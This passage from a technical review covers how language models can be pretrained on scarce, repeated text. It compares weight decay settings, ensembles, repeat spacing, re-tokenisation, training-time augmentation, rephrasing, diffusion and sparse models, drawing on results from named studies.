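w ← w − η × (g + λ × w)

Here g is the adjustment computed from recent batches, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. A parameter drifts towards zero unless the data keep pushing it away. Patterns that occur throughout a corpus push on the same parameters in nearly every batch, so the model retains them. The details of a single passage push on parameters only when that passage appears, so the model partly loses them between repeats.

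In Lovelace and colleagues' setup, one pass over 200 million unique tokens took about 3,050 steps. At the peak learning rate, weight decay with the usual λ of 0.1 would shrink a parameter with no support from the data by 6% over that pass, while a λ of 1.0 would shrink it by 46%. Because the shrinkage depends on η × λ, a weight decay tuned at one learning rate does not carry over directly to another.

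### The cost when text is plentiful

Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments at four strengths of weight decay and fitted their penalty law to each. The overfitting coefficient, P, sets how much each extra pass raises the loss. The last two columns apply the published constants to a model with 250 million parameters.

| Weight decay | Overfitting coefficient | Loss, 5 billion fresh tokens | Loss, 16 passes over 200 million tokens |
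|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 2.85 | 3.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 2.88 | 3.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.99 | 3.18 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 3.57 | 3.60 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the coefficient by about 70% but raises the loss on fresh text by 5%. At 3.0, repetition does almost no harm, but the model is worse in both columns, probably because its parameters can't grow large enough to fit even common patterns.

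Strong weight decay therefore helps only when compute is large relative to the available text. For 250 million unique tokens, the law predicts that a weight decay of 1.0 becomes better than 0.1 at about 3.2 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. To test this, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that the law predicted would be best for each setting. The cells give parameters, epochs and perplexity (lower is better).

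| Compute | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 350M, 6 epochs: 23.38 | 350M, 6 epochs: 22.93 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.91 | 550M, 6 epochs: 21.66 |
| 1 × 10^19 | 3B, 2 epochs: 23.13 | 1B, 6 epochs: 20.34 |

Doubling the compute in the last step made the model with ordinary weight decay slightly worse. The model with strong weight decay kept improving, and it was a third of the size and trained for three times as many epochs.

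The compute at which a weight decay of 1.0 becomes the best of the four settings rises steeply with the amount of unique text, from 1.1 × 10^18 operations for 100 million tokens to 1.4 × 10^19 for 400 million. Both figures are roughly 300 to 400 times the compute of a single pass over the same text at 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, four passes use only 16 times as much compute as one pass, and ten passes use 100 times as much. By this estimate, a developer who makes four passes has little reason to change the usual weight decay.

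Larger runs also support a moderate increase in weight decay. Fang and colleagues' rule is to scale it with the square root of the number of passes, but in the runs behind that rule, doubling the default worked best at two, five and ten passes alike. The runs therefore give little evidence of how weight decay should change with the number of passes. The rule also doesn't account for model size, which matters a great deal when the model has more parameters than the corpus has tokens.

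### Very strong weight decay and ensembles

*Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* investigates how good a model can become when text is scarce and compute is unlimited. In the main experiments, the researchers trained models on 200 million tokens of filtered web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the lowest loss they reached by tuning the learning rate and the number of epochs was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay as well.

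| Parameters | Best number of epochs | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

Loss now fell with every increase in size, approximately as

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The square-root rule would give a weight decay of only about 0.3 for eight epochs, a tenth of the tuned value. The largest model had just 0.14 unique tokens per parameter, compared with 2 in the ten-pass runs of Fang and colleagues. The best number of epochs still fell as the models grew, so strong weight decay mainly made larger models usable and did not remove the limit on passes.

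The researchers lowered the loss further with ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, with different starting parameters and data orders, and averaged the models' scores for each possible next token. As they added 300-million-parameter models to the ensemble, the loss approached 3.34, below the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Three models were enough to get below 3.43.

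Models in a large ensemble do best with more epochs and less weight decay than a model used alone. With those settings, the limit fell to 3.27. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models, so each model can overfit somewhat more. This fits the analysis by Yang, Miao and Bordelon, in which only these errors keep growing as the number of passes increases.

The researchers expressed the gains as data efficiency by estimating how much more unique text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

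| Method | Measured | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned weight decay | 2.09 times (one 1.4-billion-parameter model) | 2.29 times |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 times (five 1.4-billion-parameter models) | 5.17 times |

The limits assume unlimited model size and, for ensembles, an unlimited number of models, so the measured figures are more useful for planning. The gains were similar for corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is still thousands of times smaller than a commercial corpus. The gains also require a lot of compute. Under the researchers' rule for ensembles, which doubles the epochs and halves the weight decay, five models take ten times as much compute to train as one tuned model and five times as much to run.

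Ensembles also helped when the researchers further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. The table shows the average score on three mathematics tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6 |
| Smaller batches | 34.5 |
| Smaller batches and repeated data | 35.8 |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6 |
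| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |

The ensemble's reported 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency overstates what repetition and ensembling achieved, because the 73-billion-token run did not use the smaller batches, which alone added 3.9 points. Repeating the data added 1.3 points, and the ensemble added 4.8. Stronger weight decay did not help in this setting.

### Spacing the repeats

The order of repeated text can matter more than the number of passes, and changing it takes no extra compute. Chai and Xiong divided 1 billion tokens of web text into large blocks, called shards, and trained models with 59 million to 511 million parameters. Some models trained on all the shards in the same order on every pass, some trained on them in a new order on each pass, and some trained on each shard several times in a row before moving to the next.

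Reordering the shards changed held-out loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte, whereas consecutive repeats raised it by up to 0.46. Repetition with normal spacing had lowered these models' loss by about 0.1 at most, so placing repeats consecutively can raise loss by far more than well-spaced repetition lowers it.

Consecutive repeats also nearly removed the gap between loss on unseen text and loss on training text. For the largest model with eight passes, the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte. The model had probably fitted each shard and then forgotten it while training on later ones, so it predicted both kinds of text poorly. A small gap usually suggests little overfitting, but developers can't rely on it alone to show that repetition is harmless.

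*Train Smarter, Not Longer* schedules repeats with gaps between them, using memorisation as a guide to when a model should see text again. A developer who saves a scarce source for a short final phase brings its passes closer together, but they are still much further apart than consecutive repeats.

### Splitting the text into different tokens

Another approach keeps the text the same but varies how the tokeniser divides it. A common type of tokeniser builds tokens by merging letters and fragments according to a fixed list. BPE-dropout skips some of these merges at random, so a word that is usually one token sometimes appears as two or three. The model therefore sees a slightly different sequence of tokens on each pass.

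To test this, Chai and Xiong trained models with 45 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of web text, skipping 5% of tokeniser merges. They always measured loss with the ordinary tokenisation.

| Passes | Change in loss from re-tokenising (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

Re-tokenising greatly reduced the damage from repetition at 16 passes. The extra passes were still not worthwhile, because that run ended 0.064 bits per byte above a run with four passes and ordinary tokens.

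Turning the technique off for the last 20% of training lowered the loss by 0.015 bits per byte in runs of up to four passes, because the model could adapt to the ordinary tokens, but raised it by 0.038 in 16-pass runs. When Chai and Xiong turned it off halfway through a 16-pass run, the loss fell to 1.225 and then rose to 1.364 as the model overfit.

Re-tokenised text is up to 5% longer. In this implementation, padding also doubled the number of positions processed per step, so the extra compute could be much more than 5%. None of these runs used weight decay, and the benefit may be smaller with it.

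### Changing the prediction task

Training-time augmentation alters the text or the target on each pass, so the model rarely has to make exactly the same prediction twice. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* compared several kinds using a 150-million-parameter model and only 75 million tokens of web text. The researchers turned off all augmentation when measuring loss.

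| Change during training | Lowest loss | Epochs at lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Move a middle section to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of the input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 15% of the input tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

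Random replacement swaps some input tokens for random ones but leaves the tokens the model is trained to predict unchanged. The model has to work out from the context which input tokens are wrong, so it can't simply recall a memorised sequence. The researchers suggest that this is why random replacement worked better than hiding tokens, where a special marker shows the model which positions are missing.

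The changes helped most when the task stayed close to ordinary prediction. In the successful version of predicting ahead, the target was still the next token about 64% of the time. Choosing the target evenly from the next five tokens gave a loss of 4.016, no better than unmodified training. Some changes also worked less well together. Adding 15% random replacement to predicting ahead gave a loss of 3.995, higher than with either change alone, probably because the replacements destroyed the nearby context needed to predict further ahead.

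The best combination reached its lowest loss after 68 epochs, which takes more than four times the compute of the 16 epochs that suited ordinary training. Random replacement alone achieved 83% of the improvement with less than twice the compute of ordinary training, so it uses compute more efficiently.

The ranking mostly held when the researchers lowered the learning rate at the end of training. The best combination then reached 3.792, compared with 4.000 for ordinary training. However, all runs used an ordinary weight decay of 0.033. Stronger weight decay might have produced some of the same gain without the extra epochs, and the researchers did not test the two together.

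### Generating new text from old

A developer can also have a language model rephrase the scarce source, so later passes present the same content in new words. This may teach facts in a more usable form, as it did with the invented biographies in *Hubble*. But Kazdan and colleagues argue that paraphrases act more like repeats as models improve, so they are not equivalent to new documents.

Rephrasing requires extra compute to generate the text. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter of the generating model, while training on it takes about 6 per parameter of the model being trained. If the generating model is three times as large, generating the text takes about as much compute as one pass of training on it. The generating model may also add knowledge from its own training data. Comparing rephrasing with plain repetition therefore measures more than the effect of new wording,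 unless the generating model was trained only on the same corpus.

*Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* used an ensemble of eight models with 300 million parameters each, trained on the original 200 million tokens, to generate new text without a prompt. It then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original and generated text. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another.

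The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained without generated text. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over that single model and took an eighth of the ensemble's compute to run. The developer still has to train all eight models, generate the text and then train a ninth.

A single 300-million-parameter model also worked as the teacher, and a new model of the same size trained on the mixture reached about 3.43. This is surprising because the teacher had no information beyond the original corpus. The researchers cite a theory that such training acts as an implicit ensemble of the teacher and the new model. They also stress that the mixture must include the original text, since other studies have found that models can deteriorate when they train on generated text.

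### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. Each pass over a document corrupts a different share of it, at different positions, so one document yields many different training examples.

According to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation*, diffusion models resist overfitting on repeated text much better than standard models. Lovelace and colleagues cite *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* as evidence that how well a model tolerates repeated data depends on its training objective.

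Some of this advantage may not require diffusion. In the augmentation results, a standard model gained part of the same kind of robustness from random noise and reversed text, and strong weight decay also reduces overfitting. Comparing diffusion with a standard model that uses neither augmentation nor strong weight decay would therefore exaggerate the benefit of changing the objective. Diffusion models also need many steps to generate good text, handle variable-length outputs awkwardly and have less mature software.

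### Sparse models

In a sparse model, many parameters are zero. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, studied dynamic sparse training, which keeps the share of zeros constant but changes their positions. At intervals, the training program sets the smallest parameters to zero and activates the same number elsewhere at random. Wu and colleagues suggest that repeated text is less harmful with this method because it spreads the updates over a larger pool of parameters.

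They trained 500 models on 520 million to 2.6 billion unique tokens of C4, for up to 16 epochs. They then fitted the 2023 effective-data formula, in which R* sets how quickly repeats lose value, and let R* vary with the share of parameters set to zero. R* rose from 4.4 for ordinary models to 6.9 for models with half of their parameters set to zero. The table converts these values into fresh passes.

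| Passes | Worth in fresh passes, ordinary model | Worth in fresh passes, half zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

The difference is small at four epochs and grows with more repetition. With 1.3 billion unique tokens and around 10^20 operations, the best ordinary model had about 2 billion parameters and trained for eight epochs, while the best half-sparse model had about 1 billion non-zero parameters and trained for 12.

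Wu and colleagues estimate that a sparse model could match the best ordinary model on 1.3 billion tokens with about an eighth of the training compute. This estimate counts only operations on non-zero parameters, but current hardware and software often can't skip the zeros efficiently. About 60% of the proposed model's parameters are zero, so if the hardware processed those too, it would need roughly a third of the ordinary model's compute.

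The formula behind the estimate also cannot represent a loss that rises with repetition. Wu and colleagues used a consistent training setup across runs instead of optimising each one, so tuning weight decay might narrow the gap between sparse and ordinary models.
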